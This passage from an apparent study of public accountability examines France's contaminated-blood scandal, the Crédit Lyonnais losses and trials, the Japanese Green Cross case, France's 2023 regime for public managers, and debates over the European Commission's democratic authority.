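The new school's intake has changed more by sex than by class. Women made up 37% of ENA's entrants between 2016 and 2020, and half of the group that joined the INSP through its general examinations in September 2025, the first equal intake since 1945. The INSP had also rewritten its examinations and dropped the technical orals, so the increase can't be attributed to Talents alone. Former grant holders made up 32.3% of the 2025 group, almost exactly their share at ENA before the reform.

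That is less surprising because the competition was small. In 2021 it offered six of ENA's 89 places, and 168 of its 177 candidates had also registered for the main examination, so some of the six might have got in anyway. Bassères wanted about fifteen places in a fully separate competition. The government kept the smaller version, which was still running in 2026. The government was due to give parliament an evaluation by June 2024 but had not done so by February 2025, and Herouin-Léautey's bill proposed giving it until the end of 2027.

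## Who answered for the contaminated blood and Crédit Lyonnais failures in France?

In the 1980s, contaminated blood infected thousands of people in France with HIV. In the early 1990s, the state-owned bank Crédit Lyonnais lost so much money that taxpayers had to rescue it. Members of the grands corps held important posts in both cases, and critics concluded that the corps had caused the failures and then protected their members. This criticism is partly true of Crédit Lyonnais, but it explains little about how the blood became so dangerous.

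### Heating blood products

People with haemophilia lack a protein that makes blood clot. By the 1980s many injected a concentrate of it made from the mixed plasma of thousands of donors. One donor with HIV could contaminate a whole batch, but heating the concentrate inactivated the virus. Heat would ruin the red cells used in ordinary transfusions, so the only way to protect transfusion patients was to turn away risky donors and test everyone else's blood.

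The evidence for heating built up over two years. In May 1983 the American company Travenol-Hyland told the Centre national de transfusion sanguine (CNTS), a large blood centre in Paris, that it was switching to heated concentrates, although it could not yet promise that they would stop AIDS. The American haemophilia foundation recommended them in October 1984. According to the Sénat's *Rapport de la commission d'enquête sur le système transfusionnel français* (1992), *The Lancet* advised doctors that December to switch without waiting for final proof.

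National pride in French blood was one reason for the delay. French donors were unpaid volunteers, and many specialists assumed that this made their blood safer than plasma from paid Americans. France also wanted to be self-sufficient. Since 1982 the CNTS had been the only body allowed to import clotting products, so it controlled access to the safer foreign products that competed with its own. By the end of 1984 France made enough concentrate for its patients, but nearly all of it was unheated.

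| 1985 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | A Paris hospital finds HIV in 5 donors per 1,000 |
| 11 February | The American company Abbott applies to sell its HIV test in France |
| 28 February | Its French rival, Diagnostics Pasteur, applies |
| 2 March | The United States approves Abbott's test |
| 12 March | A health ministry epidemiologist warns that all products from Paris donor pools are probably contaminated |
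| 9 May | The prime minister's office asks for a further delay to Abbott's approval |
| 19 June | Prime minister Laurent Fabius announces compulsory testing of donors |
| 21 June | France approves Pasteur's test |
| 24 July | France approves Abbott's test |
| 1 August | Compulsory testing begins |
| 1 October | Health insurance stops paying for unheated concentrates |

### Why unheated stock stayed in use

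Michel Garretta, the doctor who ran the CNTS, wrote to the health authorities on 7 May that a three-month delay would eventually kill five to ten haemophiliacs and some of their relatives. Le Monde's *Trois ministres en procès* (1999) quotes an internal CNTS note from the same day, written on the assumption that the centre would distribute all its contaminated stock before switching.

Three weeks later Garretta told colleagues that every batch was contaminated. He reckoned that two or three donors per 1,000 carried the virus and that each batch contained plasma from 4,000 to 5,000 people. Even with the lower figures, the average batch would include plasma from eight infected donors:

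0.002 × 4,000 = 8

The chance that such a batch contained none was about one in 3,000. Jean-Pierre Allain, the CNTS's head of research, thought it was too early to rely on this estimate, although he had warned Garretta in January that 47% of French haemophiliacs were already infected.

Garretta wanted the authorities to decide whether to ban the products and to accept the financial consequences, but they didn't ban them. On 20 June the government's advisory committee on transfusion agreed that heated and unheated products could both circulate until October, and a ministerial order in July adopted that timetable. The CNTS told its staff to give heated products to patients who had tested negative for the virus and to use up the unheated stock on those who already had it. The regional centre in Lille worked under the same rules but switched entirely to heated products that summer, so the CNTS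 could have chosen differently.

### Why the American test had to wait

At first the national health laboratory had a scientific reason to hesitate. One of its specialists thought Abbott had tested too small a sample, and 3% of the results were false positives. *French Litigation over HIV and Blood* adds that French officials were wary because French and American scientists were disputing who had discovered the virus.

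By late April this reason no longer applied. The laboratory's director, Robert Netter, told the junior health minister's office that further delay could lead to a case before the Conseil d'État for abuse of power. The minister's adviser, Claude Weisselberg, wrote on 8 May that the two tests were of similar quality and that the approval process had let Pasteur make up several weeks.

The next day François Gros, a biologist who advised the prime minister, chaired a meeting of officials from the ministries. Abbott's test cost half as much as Pasteur's, and the prime minister's office feared Abbott's would capture the French market. Weisselberg doubted that general testing would do much for public health. The social affairs ministry objected to the cost of 200 to 400 million francs a year, and the finance ministry's representative shared its concern. The prime minister's office then asked the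 laboratory to hold Abbott's file "some time" longer.

The Sénat's inquiry blamed the delay on commercial interests, budget worries, disagreement about whether testing was useful, and officials who dealt with the problems one at a time. It concluded that testing could have begun in June at the latest. Jean-Pierre Soulier, Garretta's predecessor, estimated that about 30 patients became infected in each week of delay, or 200 to 300 in all. A court-appointed expert later found that France could have avoided nearly 300 infections in 1985, including those of haemophiliacs.

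Even so, France made testing compulsory two months before Britain and West Germany. French transfusions were unusually dangerous mainly because centres collected blood from people at high risk of infection. In 1983 the health directorate told transfusion centres to exclude these donors, but more than half of the centres ignored the instruction completely. In January 1984 the head of the prison service encouraged more collections in large prisons, where many inmates had injected drugs. Blood from prisons made up 0.37% of donations but caused about a quarter of the infections. In 1986, when every donation was being tested, one in 2,000 was infected in France, compared with one in 50,000 in Britain.

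### How many people were infected?

By 1989, about 1,200 of the roughly 2,700 French haemophiliacs under treatment had HIV. The number of people infected by ordinary transfusions is much less certain. The Sénat's inquiry estimated 4,000 to 5,000, but its chairman wrote of 8,000 to 10,000 victims overall. Hospitals had not systematically tested past patients, some people refused a test, and others didn't know they had received blood during an operation.

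AIDS cases are easier to count than infections. By early 1999, 1,799 transfusion patients and 582 haemophiliacs had developed the disease, and three-quarters of them had died.

### The doctors' trial

The affair became a national scandal in 1991, when the journalist Anne-Marie Casteret published internal CNTS documents. The government's social affairs inspectorate then investigated and revealed the meeting of 9 May. The inspectorate's head, Michel Lucas, was an awkward choice to lead the investigation because he had co-chaired a committee on health in prisons with the official who had encouraged blood collection there.

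| Level | Person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blood centre | Michel Garretta, director | Four years in prison and a fine of 500,000 francs |
| Blood centre | Jean-Pierre Allain, head of research | Four years, two of them suspended |
| Health ministry | Jacques Roux, director general of health | Four years suspended, cut to three on appeal |
| Health laboratory | Robert Netter, director | Acquitted in 1992, one year suspended on appeal in 1993 |
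| Ministers' offices and others | 30 people in the second investigation | Case dismissed in 2002 |
| Government | Laurent Fabius, prime minister | Acquitted in 1999 |
| Government | Georgina Dufoix, social affairs minister | Acquitted in 1999 |
| Government | Edmond Hervé, junior health minister | Convicted in 1999 without a penalty |

The court convicted Garretta and Allain of deceiving patients about the quality of a product, an offence from consumer law. Many victims found it insulting that the law treated a fatal infection like mislabelled food, and wanted a trial for poisoning. The charge concerned only the concentrates for haemophiliacs, so it excluded most victims.

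The doctors, who did not belong to the grands corps, received the only prison sentences in the affair. Garretta deserved blame for continuing to sell contaminated stock, but he had no part in the meeting that delayed Abbott's test. He said from Boston, before returning to France and going to prison, that he would not be punished for other people's cowardice.

### The ministers' trial

French ministers can't be tried in an ordinary court for what they do in office. Until 1993 parliament had to send them before the Haute Cour, a court made up of members of parliament. The Haute Cour's investigators found that too much time had passed to prosecute the blood case. Parliament then amended the constitution to create the Cour de justice de la République (CJR), which has three professional judges and twelve members of parliament. Victims can complain to it directly, although a panel of judges filters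 the complaints.

The CJR tried Fabius, Dufoix and Hervé in February 1999 for involuntary manslaughter and injury. Its investigating judges believed that Fabius had put Pasteur's commercial interests first. The public prosecutor, Jean-François Burgelin, disagreed and asked for acquittals. Le Monde's *Procès du sang : l'énorme malentendu* reports that the prosecution criticised the whole procedure for confusing political responsibility with criminal guilt. The trial was one-sided because no prosecutor argued for a conviction and victims lacked the usual right to join as parties.

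The court acquitted Fabius and Dufoix on 9 March. Le Monde's *Sang : Fabius et Dufoix relaxés, Hervé condamné* quotes the court's finding that Fabius had helped speed up compulsory testing. The Independent reports that the court reprimanded Dufoix for incompetence. The court found Hervé guilty over two victims because he had failed to keep untested blood from before August out of use. It gave him no penalty, partly because it found that years of public accusation had already undermined his presumption of innocence.

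POZ's *The End of L'Affaire* argues that the French elite was never likely to bring down one of its own. Fabius had graduated from ENA and was a member of the Conseil d'État, and he was president of the National Assembly when six of its members helped to judge him. These ties are a good reason to distrust the court, but a weaker reason to think its verdict was wrong. Transfusion specialists had been pressing for compulsory testing for weeks before Fabius announced it, but France introduced it before Britain and West Germany. In September 1985, 87% of French doctors thought the fear of AIDS was exaggerated.

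### "Responsible but not guilty"

Dufoix had said in her defence on television in 1991 that she belonged to a long chain of people who had underestimated the risk, but that she did not feel guilty. The French shortened this to "responsable mais pas coupable" ("responsible but not guilty"), and it became a byword for politicians who escape the consequences of their decisions.

The distinction between political responsibility and criminal guilt is sensible. A minister answers politically for a whole ministry, including mistakes by people the minister has never met, and the usual penalty is losing office. A criminal court needs proof that the minister personally committed an offence. But the distinction will satisfy people only if someone imposes the political penalty. The government had lost the 1986 election for other reasons, five years before the scandal broke, and when it broke Dufoix had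 no ministerial post to resign from.

### What happened to the advisers

Victims' complaints led to a second investigation, this time for poisoning, under the judge Marie-Odile Bertella-Geffroy. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Sang contaminé : décision le 10 janvier* counts 30 people under investigation. They included several ministers' advisers, Fabius's former chief of staff Louis Schweitzer, and Jean-Baptiste Brunet, the epidemiologist who had written the March warning.

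The Paris court of appeal dismissed the case against all of them in July 2002. The Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, upheld the decision on 18 June 2003, ruling that poisoning requires an intention to kill. The ruling was probably legally correct, because nobody had shown that officials wanted patients to die. It also meant that the advisers never stood trial for their part in the delay to the American test, although the ministers' trial had covered that delay.

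The advisers' position made it hard to hold anyone responsible. They spoke for their ministers at the 9 May meeting, but legally the decisions belonged to the ministers. Fabius's lawyers said he had never seen the minutes. A minister can therefore plead ignorance of what an adviser did, while the adviser can say the minister had the power to decide. French ministers' offices are especially prone to this problem because they do so much of the real work of government.

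The state did accept liability for compensation. A law of December 1991 set up a fund for everyone infected by blood products. In April 1993 the Conseil d'État held the state at fault for infections between November 1984, when Brunet first presented the danger to the advisory committee, and October 1985. Fabius was a member of the Conseil d'État and one of his advisers had been a member too, yet its judges ruled against his government's handling of the affair.

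### The Japanese case

About 40% of Japan's haemophiliacs were infected, mostly by imported American plasma products. The main Japanese supplier, Green Cross, employed several retired health ministry officials, another example of amakudari. One of them, Matsushita Renzo, became its president. Japan approved heated concentrates for the most common form of haemophilia in July 1985, more than two years after the United States did. Green Cross kept selling unheated products after safer ones were available.

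In 2000 an Osaka court sentenced Matsushita and two other former presidents of the company to prison. In 2001 a Tokyo court convicted Matsumura Akihito, who had headed the ministry division responsible for blood products, of professional negligence. A man with liver disease had died after receiving an unheated product in April 1986, and the court held that Matsumura should have had such products withdrawn by then. It acquitted him over a haemophiliac treated in 1985, when the danger was less clear. He received a suspended one-year sentence, which Japan's Supreme Court upheld in 2008.

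The Japanese courts went further against Matsumura than the French courts did against ministers' advisers, because they convicted him for failing to use his powers as an official. But he was only a division head, and no Japanese minister stood trial. The former officials at Green Cross may have made the ministry more lenient, but they can't explain the whole delay, because France made a similar mistake to protect Diagnostics Pasteur, and the pressure there came through ordinary lobbying of ministers' offices.

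### How Crédit Lyonnais lost the money

Jean-Yves Haberer belonged to the finance inspectorate and had directed the Treasury, the finance ministry's most prestigious department. The government put him in charge of Crédit Lyonnais in 1988. He wanted to build a European rival to Deutsche Bank, so he bought foreign banks, lent heavily and took stakes in industrial companies. The bank's assets roughly doubled in five years. A Dutch subsidiary financed an Italian businessman's purchase of the Hollywood studio MGM, and the bank ended up owning the studio when he could not repay. Other subsidiaries lent to property developers shortly before French property prices collapsed.

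Politicians encouraged some of this. Pierre Bérégovoy, the finance minister from 1988 to 1992, wanted state banks to support French industry, and Crédit Lyonnais bought a fifth of the state-owned steelmaker Usinor-Sacilor. The government avoided putting its own money into the steelmaker, and the bank took on the risk.

The Treasury was supposed to supervise the bank on behalf of its owner, the state. Jean-Claude Trichet, another finance inspector, directed the Treasury from 1987 to 1993. Jacques de Larosière, the governor of the Banque de France, chaired the banking regulator. He was also a finance inspector and a former director of the Treasury. Haberer, himself a former Treasury director, therefore answered to two men from his own corps.

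Crédit Lyonnais lost 1.8 billion francs in 1992, 6.9 billion in 1993 and 12.1 billion in 1994. In November 1993 a new government removed Haberer but put him in charge of another financial institution, Crédit national. It dismissed him a few months later, once the scale of the losses was public. His appointment to Crédit national is some of the best evidence that the system protected its members.

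### What it cost taxpayers

In 1995 the state moved Crédit Lyonnais's bad assets into a separate company, the Consortium de réalisation (CDR), to be sold off. Documents published by the Assemblée nationale put the portfolio at €28.3 billion. The Cour des comptes calculated in 2000 that the rescue had cost the state about €20 billion. That figure excluded €2.2 billion from the sale of the state's last shares in 2002, according to a ministerial reply to the Assemblée nationale. Subtracting it gives roughly €17.8 billion, before later payments in either direction. EUobserver's *Jean-Claude Trichet cleared* gives €31 billion, which probably measures the support before the state recovered anything.

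A Crédit Lyonnais subsidiary had secretly helped to take over an American insurer, Executive Life, and in 2003 the bank and the CDR agreed to pay $575 million to settle with the American authorities. According to another reply to the Assemblée nationale, the CDR's share was $475 million, so French taxpayers indirectly bore most of the cost.

The businessman Bernard Tapie also claimed that the bank had cheated him when it sold the sportswear company Adidas for him. In 2008 arbitrators awarded him about €400 million from the CDR, but a court annulled the award in 2015. The CJR convicted Christine Lagarde, who had been finance minister in 2008, of negligence for not challenging the award. Like Hervé, she received no penalty. She kept her job as head of the International Monetary Fund and later became president of the European Central Bank.

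### The inquiry and the trials

The National Assembly opened an inquiry into Crédit Lyonnais in 1994, chaired by its own president, Philippe Séguin. The inquiry criticised both Haberer's strategy and the state's weak supervision. It was the kind of parliamentary investigation Weber had recommended, and it made the Treasury explain itself in public. But it came after most of the money had been lost, and it could not punish anyone.

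A criminal trial followed in 2003. The Irish Times' *Trichet cleared of wrongdoing* reports that the prosecution accused Trichet of helping to spread false information and publish inaccurate accounts between 1991 and 1993. The prosecution asked for a suspended sentence of ten months, which would have ended his chances of becoming president of the European Central Bank. The court acquitted him on 18 June 2003, the same day that the Cour de cassation ended the blood case, and he became the bank's president that November. The court also acquitted Larosière, but gave Haberer a suspended sentence of 18 months and a fine of €50,000.

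Trichet was acquitted of falsifying accounts, but the court didn't have to decide whether he had been a good supervisor. In 2006 a special court for budgetary discipline fined Haberer another €59,000 over a subsidiary. No court dealt with why the Treasury let the bank grow so fast, the question that mattered most to taxpayers.

### Did the corps cause these failures?

In the blood case, doctors ran the CNTS, the health directorate and the laboratory. The grands corps were better represented on Prime Minister Fabius's staff. In April 1985 Schweitzer, a finance inspector, passed Fabius a note from the industry adviser, a Mines engineer whom Diagnostics Pasteur had lobbied heavily. Schweitzer added that he was convinced the government should not spend 200 to 400 million francs a year on testing. Training may have made these men think first about industry and budgets, but a finance ministry in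 a country without such corps could easily have produced the same note.

Foreign infection rates also count against the theory. The Sénat's inquiry reproduced 1989 estimates that 45% of French haemophiliacs had the virus, compared with 44% in Britain, 48–61% in West Germany and 60–90% in the United States. The rate in Belgium was only 7.5%, largely because it made its products from small groups of closely monitored donors. Officials can also evade responsibility without having trained together. Britain has no grands corps, but its public inquiry did not finish until 2024, and by then no British court had convicted a minister or official over the infections.

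Scientific uncertainty is a reasonable excuse for conduct in 1983 and much of 1984, but a poor one for the summer of 1985, when the CNTS believed its own stock was contaminated and had a safer product to offer.

Shared membership matters more at Crédit Lyonnais, because a supervisor may trust a colleague who has done the same job and be embarrassed to send inspectors into that colleague's bank. But in the same years other finance inspectors ran Société Générale and Crédit commercial de France, both privatised in 1987, and neither bank needed a rescue. This suggests that state ownership did more harm than the corps did, because it let ministers use the bank for their own purposes and let Haberer take risks without shareholders who could sell their shares.

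Bad accounts also hid the problem, and the property crash hurt other lenders. Members of a different administrative corps, at the Cour des comptes, had warned the government in 1992 about excessive property lending by public banks. Swedish banks and American savings and loan associations, where the French corps had no role, also needed huge public rescues in the same period. The inspectors' corps probably weakened supervision of Crédit Lyonnais and made the loss larger, but the bank would probably have been in trouble anyway.

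### New health agencies

The CNTS had collected blood, made blood products, controlled imports and advised the state on safety. Reforms after the scandal separated these jobs. In 1993 parliament created a blood agency and a medicines agency, and clotting products became medicines that needed a licence. A 1998 law set up broader agencies for health products, food safety and disease surveillance. In 2000 a single public body took over blood collection.

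Separate agencies don't guarantee good decisions. Mediator, a diabetes drug that many people took to lose weight, stayed on sale until 2009 despite warnings that it damaged heart valves. In 2021 a Paris court found the medicines agency guilty of causing deaths and injuries through negligence and fined it €303,000. The conviction was some progress toward accountability, although the public pays the fine.

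### The 2023 regime for public managers

France has also changed how it punishes financial mistakes. Previously, public accountants had to repay irregular payments out of their own pockets, at least in theory, while the managers who ordered the spending faced a rarely used special court. An ordinance of March 2022 abolished the accountants' special liability and created one regime for all public managers (Cour des comptes, 2024). The new regime took effect on 1 January 2023. A chamber of the Cour des comptes hears cases first, and a separate financial appeal court can review them.

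Henon and Goupil (2025), in *Atteinte à la probité et responsabilité financière des gestionnaires publics*, place the regime between criminal law and ordinary management discipline. The main offence is a serious breach of financial rules that causes significant financial harm. Other offences include giving someone an unjustified advantage and failing to pay what a court has ordered. The maximum penalty is a fine of six months' pay. Ministers are exempt, and local elected politicians are liable only in certain cases. Ministers' advisers are covered, which partly closes the gap that the blood case exposed, but only for financial offences. An official who can show an order from a properly informed minister escapes punishment.

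The first rulings have mostly concerned small sums and little-known organisations. Académie de Caen's *La responsabilité des gestionnaires publics* (2025) lists fines of €10,000 for the mayor of Ajaccio, in Corsica, over a court judgment worth €186,600, and €7,000 for a former hospital director on a Caribbean island. La Gazette des communes' *La réforme de la responsabilité financière des gestionnaires publics 3 ans après* (2025) includes a case from the Eure département in which careless checks led to improper payments. Simon Associés' *Lettre des Affaires Publiques* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the appeal court confirmed fines of €4,000 and €2,500 for two heads of a mutual fund on Réunion who had broken accounting rules.

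The chamber issued 20 rulings in its first two years (Chambre régionale des comptes Bretagne, 2025). By March 2026 it had reached case number 50, about an arts association in New Caledonia (Cour des comptes, *Arrêt n° S-2026-0200*, 2026). It works faster and more regularly than the old system, and publication in the state's official journal may hurt a manager more than a small fine. A hospital director now has good reason to obey a court order. Someone who ran a state bank as Haberer did could also face the chamber, but the maximum fine would be six months' salary, and the minister who encouraged the bank's expansion could not be fined.

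## Does the European Commission have enough democratic authority for its power?

When France rescued Crédit Lyonnais, it needed permission from the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU). In 1998 the Commission approved the aid on condition that the government privatised the bank by October 1999. French voters had not elected the commissioners and could not vote them out. Critics call this the EU's democratic deficit, meaning its powers have outgrown voters' control over them.

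The Commission is a non-majoritarian institution, meaning a public body with legal powers that is neither elected nor directly run by elected politicians. Courts and independent central banks are also non-majoritarian institutions. Most of these bodies have one main job, but the Commission has several.

### What the Commission can do

Almost every EU law starts as a Commission proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of national ministers, can then amend, pass or reject it. They can ask the Commission for a proposal but usually can't force it to make one.

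In competition policy the Commission takes the decisions itself. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, block mergers and forbid state subsidies, so EDF needs its approval to finance the new reactors. In 2019 it blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens and Alstom that the German and French governments wanted. That is clearer evidence of power than anything in the history of Japan's MITI, which rarely got its way against determined opposition.

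The Commission also writes many of the detailed rules that laws leave open. Parliament or the Council can veto some of these rules, but a veto by Parliament needs the votes of 361 of its 720 members. In October 2026, Parliament voted down a motion about the Commission's rules for certifying carbon farming by 407 votes to 199, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Roll-Call Votes in the European Parliament* (2026).

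For other rules, the Commission must put its draft to a committee of national officials. A large majority of governments can stop the draft, but if there is no such majority for or against it, the Commission can often go ahead. It did this in 2023, when it renewed the weedkiller glyphosate's licence for ten years. This sometimes suits governments, because they can avoid voting for something unpopular and then blame Brussels.

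National authorities carry out most EU law. The Commission enforces a few laws directly, including parts of the EU AI Act.

### How commissioners and officials get their jobs

The 27 commissioners, one from each member country, serve five-year terms. After each European election, the national leaders nominate a president, whom Parliament must elect by a majority of all its members. The other governments then each nominate a commissioner. Parliament's committees question the nominees, and in 2019 they rejected three, from France, Hungary and Romania. Parliament then votes on the whole team. Sieps' *The Centre Is Holding* (2026) records that the current Commission won this vote by 370 to 282 in November 2024, with 36 abstentions.

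Most commissioners are former ministers or other politicians, so the Commission is less technocratic than its reputation suggests. The treaties require commissioners to be independent of their national governments, but many hope to resume a political career at home.

Career officials enter through competitive examinations run by a selection office that the EU institutions share. Successful candidates join a reserve list, from which departments choose people to interview. The Commission has no equivalent of the French exit ranking or corps, and its staff rules forbid reserving a post for any nationality. As in France, though, working in a politician's private office can greatly speed up a career.

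Martin Selmayr ran the private office of Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president from 2014 to 2019. At a single meeting in February 2018, the commissioners made Selmayr deputy secretary-general and then secretary-general, the highest career post. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, found four instances of maladministration in the appointment but couldn't overturn it. Parliament called for Selmayr to resign but had no power to dismiss an official, and he stayed until Juncker's term was nearly over.

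### Majone: regulation and credible promises

The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone gave the best-known defence of leaving a body like the Commission unelected. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) starts from the EU's small budget, which was less than 1.3% of the Union's GDP and had to balance. The Commission therefore could not gain influence by spending, but it could by writing rules, because companies and national governments bore most of the cost of following them.

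Majone thought European governments had begun to delegate much more mainly because a government can't bind its successors, so other people have little reason to believe its long-term promises. He accepted that delegation also saves legislators time and helps them avoid blame, but thought neither explained the increase. He also questioned whether politicians delegate because experts know more, pointing out that politicians write very detailed tax laws themselves and can hire advisers.

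One of his examples was the price of public utilities. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company is considering spending €100 million on a power line that will last ten years and cost €2 million a year to run. The government promises to let the company charge customers a total of €13 million a year. Ignoring interest, the company would make a profit of €10 million over the ten years.

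Once the line exists, the company can't move it. A government facing an election could cut the charges to €5 million a year, and the company would keep the line running because that still covers the running costs. It would lose €70 million overall:

10 × (€5m − €2m) − €100m = −€70m

The company can foresee this, so it may refuse to build even if the minister is sincere. It is more likely to invest if an independent regulator sets the charges.

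Promises between countries are even harder to believe. Suppose several governments agree to fine polluters heavily. Each is tempted to go easy on its own factories, and the others can't easily tell, because inspectors need some discretion. If the Commission supervises enforcement, every government has more reason to think the others will comply.

This argument works only for questions of efficiency, where a good decision can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. Majone thought that decisions about redistribution, such as how much the rich should pay towards poorer people's pensions, belonged to elected politicians within a single country, where people have enough in common to accept the result. Because Europeans wanted a common market but preferred to keep democratic politics national, he concluded that the democratic deficit was "democratically justified".

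He still wanted strict controls on regulators. He thought they should have narrow goals, so that outsiders could judge their results, and should give reasons for their decisions, so that courts and critics could test them. Politicians should be able to overrule them, but only openly and with some political damage to themselves. In Germany, for example, the economics minister could approve a merger that the cartel office had banned, but first had to get the opinion of another independent body.

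### Moravcsik: indirect elections, narrow powers and many vetoes

*In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (Moravcsik, 2002) argues that critics were comparing the EU with an ideal democracy instead of real ones. Voters elect the European Parliament directly and also elect the national governments that run the Council. Governments can instruct or recall their representatives in Brussels at any time.

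The EU's powers were also narrow. It had no police or army and little power to tax, and it employed fewer people than a modest European city did. None of the five issues that mattered most to voters in western Europe (health care, education, law and order, pensions and social security, and taxation) was mainly an EU responsibility. The EU had the most freedom in areas such as central banking and competition policy, which many democracies also keep away from elected politicians. Moravcsik admitted that the European Central Bank (ECB) was more independent than any national central bank he knew of, and that there was no compelling reason for this.

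Finally, many people could block an ordinary law. It needed a Commission proposal, Parliament's consent and, at the time, at least 74% of the governments' weighted votes. The courts could then strike it down.

This is a very good answer to people who fear a European superstate, but vetoes also protect laws that voters no longer want. Repealing a law requires another Commission proposal and another broad agreement, so a change of government in one country, or even in ten, may achieve nothing. An outvoted minister can't do much for voters at home either.

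### Follesdal and Hix: losers and rival leaders

Follesdal and Hix replied to Majone and Moravcsik in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006). They accepted that independent bodies should handle matters such as food safety, but argued that Majone's case for delegation doesn't cover most EU regulation, which creates losers as well as winners. For example, opening a national market helps exporters but hurts companies that sold only at home, and limits on factory emissions help the neighbours at the owner's expense.

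Critics are right that EU policies create losers, but this alone doesn't show that the Commission should be elected. Elected politicians in Parliament and the Council already vote on the laws that create most of the losers. The objection matters more when the Commission decides alone or declines to propose a change that the losers want.

Their second, stronger argument is that a democracy needs an opposition with its own leaders and programme, so that voters can replace the people in charge without abandoning the whole system. Both national and European elections are mostly about national questions. A voter who dislikes the EU's economic policy can't choose a rival Commission with a different policy, and may turn against the EU itself instead.

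Moravcsik said voters wouldn't take part because EU matters didn't interest them much. Follesdal and Hix answered that people become interested in a subject partly because politicians argue about it. They accepted that EU policies might already be close to what the average voter wanted, but said that nothing guaranteed this would last and that voters might want something else after a proper debate.

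Follesdal and Hix proposed an open contest for the Commission presidency, with candidates publishing manifestos before the European elections. But an openly partisan Commission would be less credible as a referee, because a government it fined could say its political opponents were punishing it. They suggested moving jobs such as merger control to separate agencies, which would reduce this problem, but the Commission still does both political work and refereeing.

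### The euro crisis as a test

From 2010, Greece, Ireland, Portugal and other countries had to borrow from their European partners because private lenders wanted too much interest or wouldn't lend at all. The Commission, the ECB and the International Monetary Fund, known together as the troika, negotiated the loan conditions and checked whether the borrowers met them. The conditions covered taxes, wages and pensions in detail.

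Majone had changed his mind by 2014, when his paper *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default* warned that the EU risked losing its democratic legitimacy altogether. He reported that in 2011 the German parliament's finance committee had discussed Ireland's budget plans before the Irish parliament saw them. Germany's constitutional court required the German parliament to know what risks the country was taking on, so the committee's members were doing their duty to German voters at the expense of Irish ones.

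New rules also gave the Commission a role in reviewing ordinary national budgets. Euro countries must send it their plans by 15 October, and it gives its opinion by the end of November, leaving national parliaments about a month to adopt the final version. In 2018 Italy became the first country to have its budget sent back. The Italian government then cut its planned deficit from 2.4% to about 2% of GDP, but investors were also demanding higher interest on its debt, so the Commission was not the only source of pressure.

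The crisis supported Majone's original theory more than his conclusion about the EU. He had said that unelected bodies lack the authority to redistribute, and the worst conflicts came when the Commission helped to decide whose pensions to cut. But his assumption that the EU would stick to regulation proved wrong. The EU has moved further beyond regulation since 2020, when governments let the Commission borrow up to €750 billion (in 2018 prices) for recovery from the pandemic, more than half of it for grants.

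The crisis also partly supports his argument about credible promises. In 2003 the finance ministers suspended action against France and Germany for running excessive deficits, although the Commission wanted to continue. Governments were evidently poor at enforcing the rules on one another. But the Commission wasn't reliably strict either. In 2016 it recommended cancelling fines on Spain and Portugal, and Juncker said that France had received leeway "because it is France".

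Moravcsik had predicted stability "barring a severe crisis", so the euro crisis doesn't strictly refute him. He was right that governments were in charge, since the lenders' finance ministers approved the main decisions. But he had also argued that the EU stayed out of the issues voters cared about most, and this was no longer true in the borrowing countries. Through the governments they elected, German voters had far more influence than Greek voters. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum, and about a week later their government accepted terms that were at least as harsh.

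Follesdal and Hix were right that decisions that leave some people much worse off need open political argument, but an elected Commission president might not have helped Greece. Greeks made up about 2% of the EU's population, and a candidate could have won easily by promising voters in other countries to be tough on debtors. The Commission probably has enough democratic authority to judge mergers and test pesticides, where its goals are narrow and courts can review its reasoning, but it doesn't have enough to decide how a country should divide spending cuts. A European election would only partly fix that.

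### Courts and the duty to give reasons

The founding treaties required the Commission to give reasons for its decisions. According to Majone, the member states had no such general rule at the time. Judges can annul a decision if the reasons are missing or the evidence is too weak. The chipmaker Intel got a €1.06 billion fine annulled in this way, but the Commission had imposed it in 2009 and the final judgment came in 2024. The review was independent, but few companies or citizens could afford a fifteen-year case.

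A more famous case involved Juncker's successor, Ursula von der Leyen, who exchanged text messages with Albert Bourla, the head of Pfizer, while the Commission was buying Covid-19 vaccines. In 2022 Matina Stevi, a journalist at *The New York Times*, asked to see the messages, and the Commission replied that it didn't hold them. After an earlier request, the Ombudsman had already told the Commission that text messages could count as official documents.

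On 14 May 2025, the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to give access to the messages, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Access to documents* (2025). Courts normally believe an institution that says a document doesn't exist. But interviews with both von der Leyen and Bourla gave good evidence that the messages had existed, so the Commission had to explain credibly why it couldn't find them. It had not said where it had looked, whether anyone had deleted the messages, or whether von der Leyen had changed phones.

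Patrin (2025), in *This is not a text message*, notes that the ruling was narrow. The judges relied on the general principle of good administration and did not decide which messages officials must register and keep. They also couldn't make the Commission produce messages that no longer existed. The case is a modern version of Weber's official secret, but a journalist and a court forced the Commission to admit how little it could explain.

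### The fall of the Santer Commission

Only one Commission, led by Jacques Santer, has resigned over its own conduct. In late 1998 Paul van Buitenen, a Commission auditor, gave members of Parliament documents about fraud and favouritism, and the Commission suspended him on half pay. In January 1999 Parliament rejected a motion to dismiss the Commission by 293 votes to 232, but got it to accept an inquiry by five independent experts.

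They reported on 15 March that they had found little evidence that commissioners had enriched themselves, but described poor control of spending and several cases of favouritism. In the most serious case, Édith Cresson, a former French prime minister, had arranged for her dentist to be hired as a scientific adviser. All twenty commissioners resigned that night, because Parliament would probably have dismissed them otherwise.

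This is one of the best examples of accountability in any of the four cases. An insider raised the alarm, independent experts investigated, and the commissioners lost their jobs within months. But Parliament couldn't dismiss Cresson alone, so commissioners who had done nothing wrong lost their jobs too. In 2006 the Court of Justice found that she had breached her duties but let her keep her full pension. Like Edmond Hervé and Christine Lagarde in France, she was found at fault but received no further penalty.

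### Lead candidates

In 2014 the European parties tried something close to the contest that Follesdal and Hix had proposed. Each named a lead candidate for Commission president, and Parliament insisted that the national leaders nominate the winner. Juncker, whose centre-right party had won the most seats, got the job despite British and Hungarian opposition. Turnout was 42.6%, slightly lower than in 2009.

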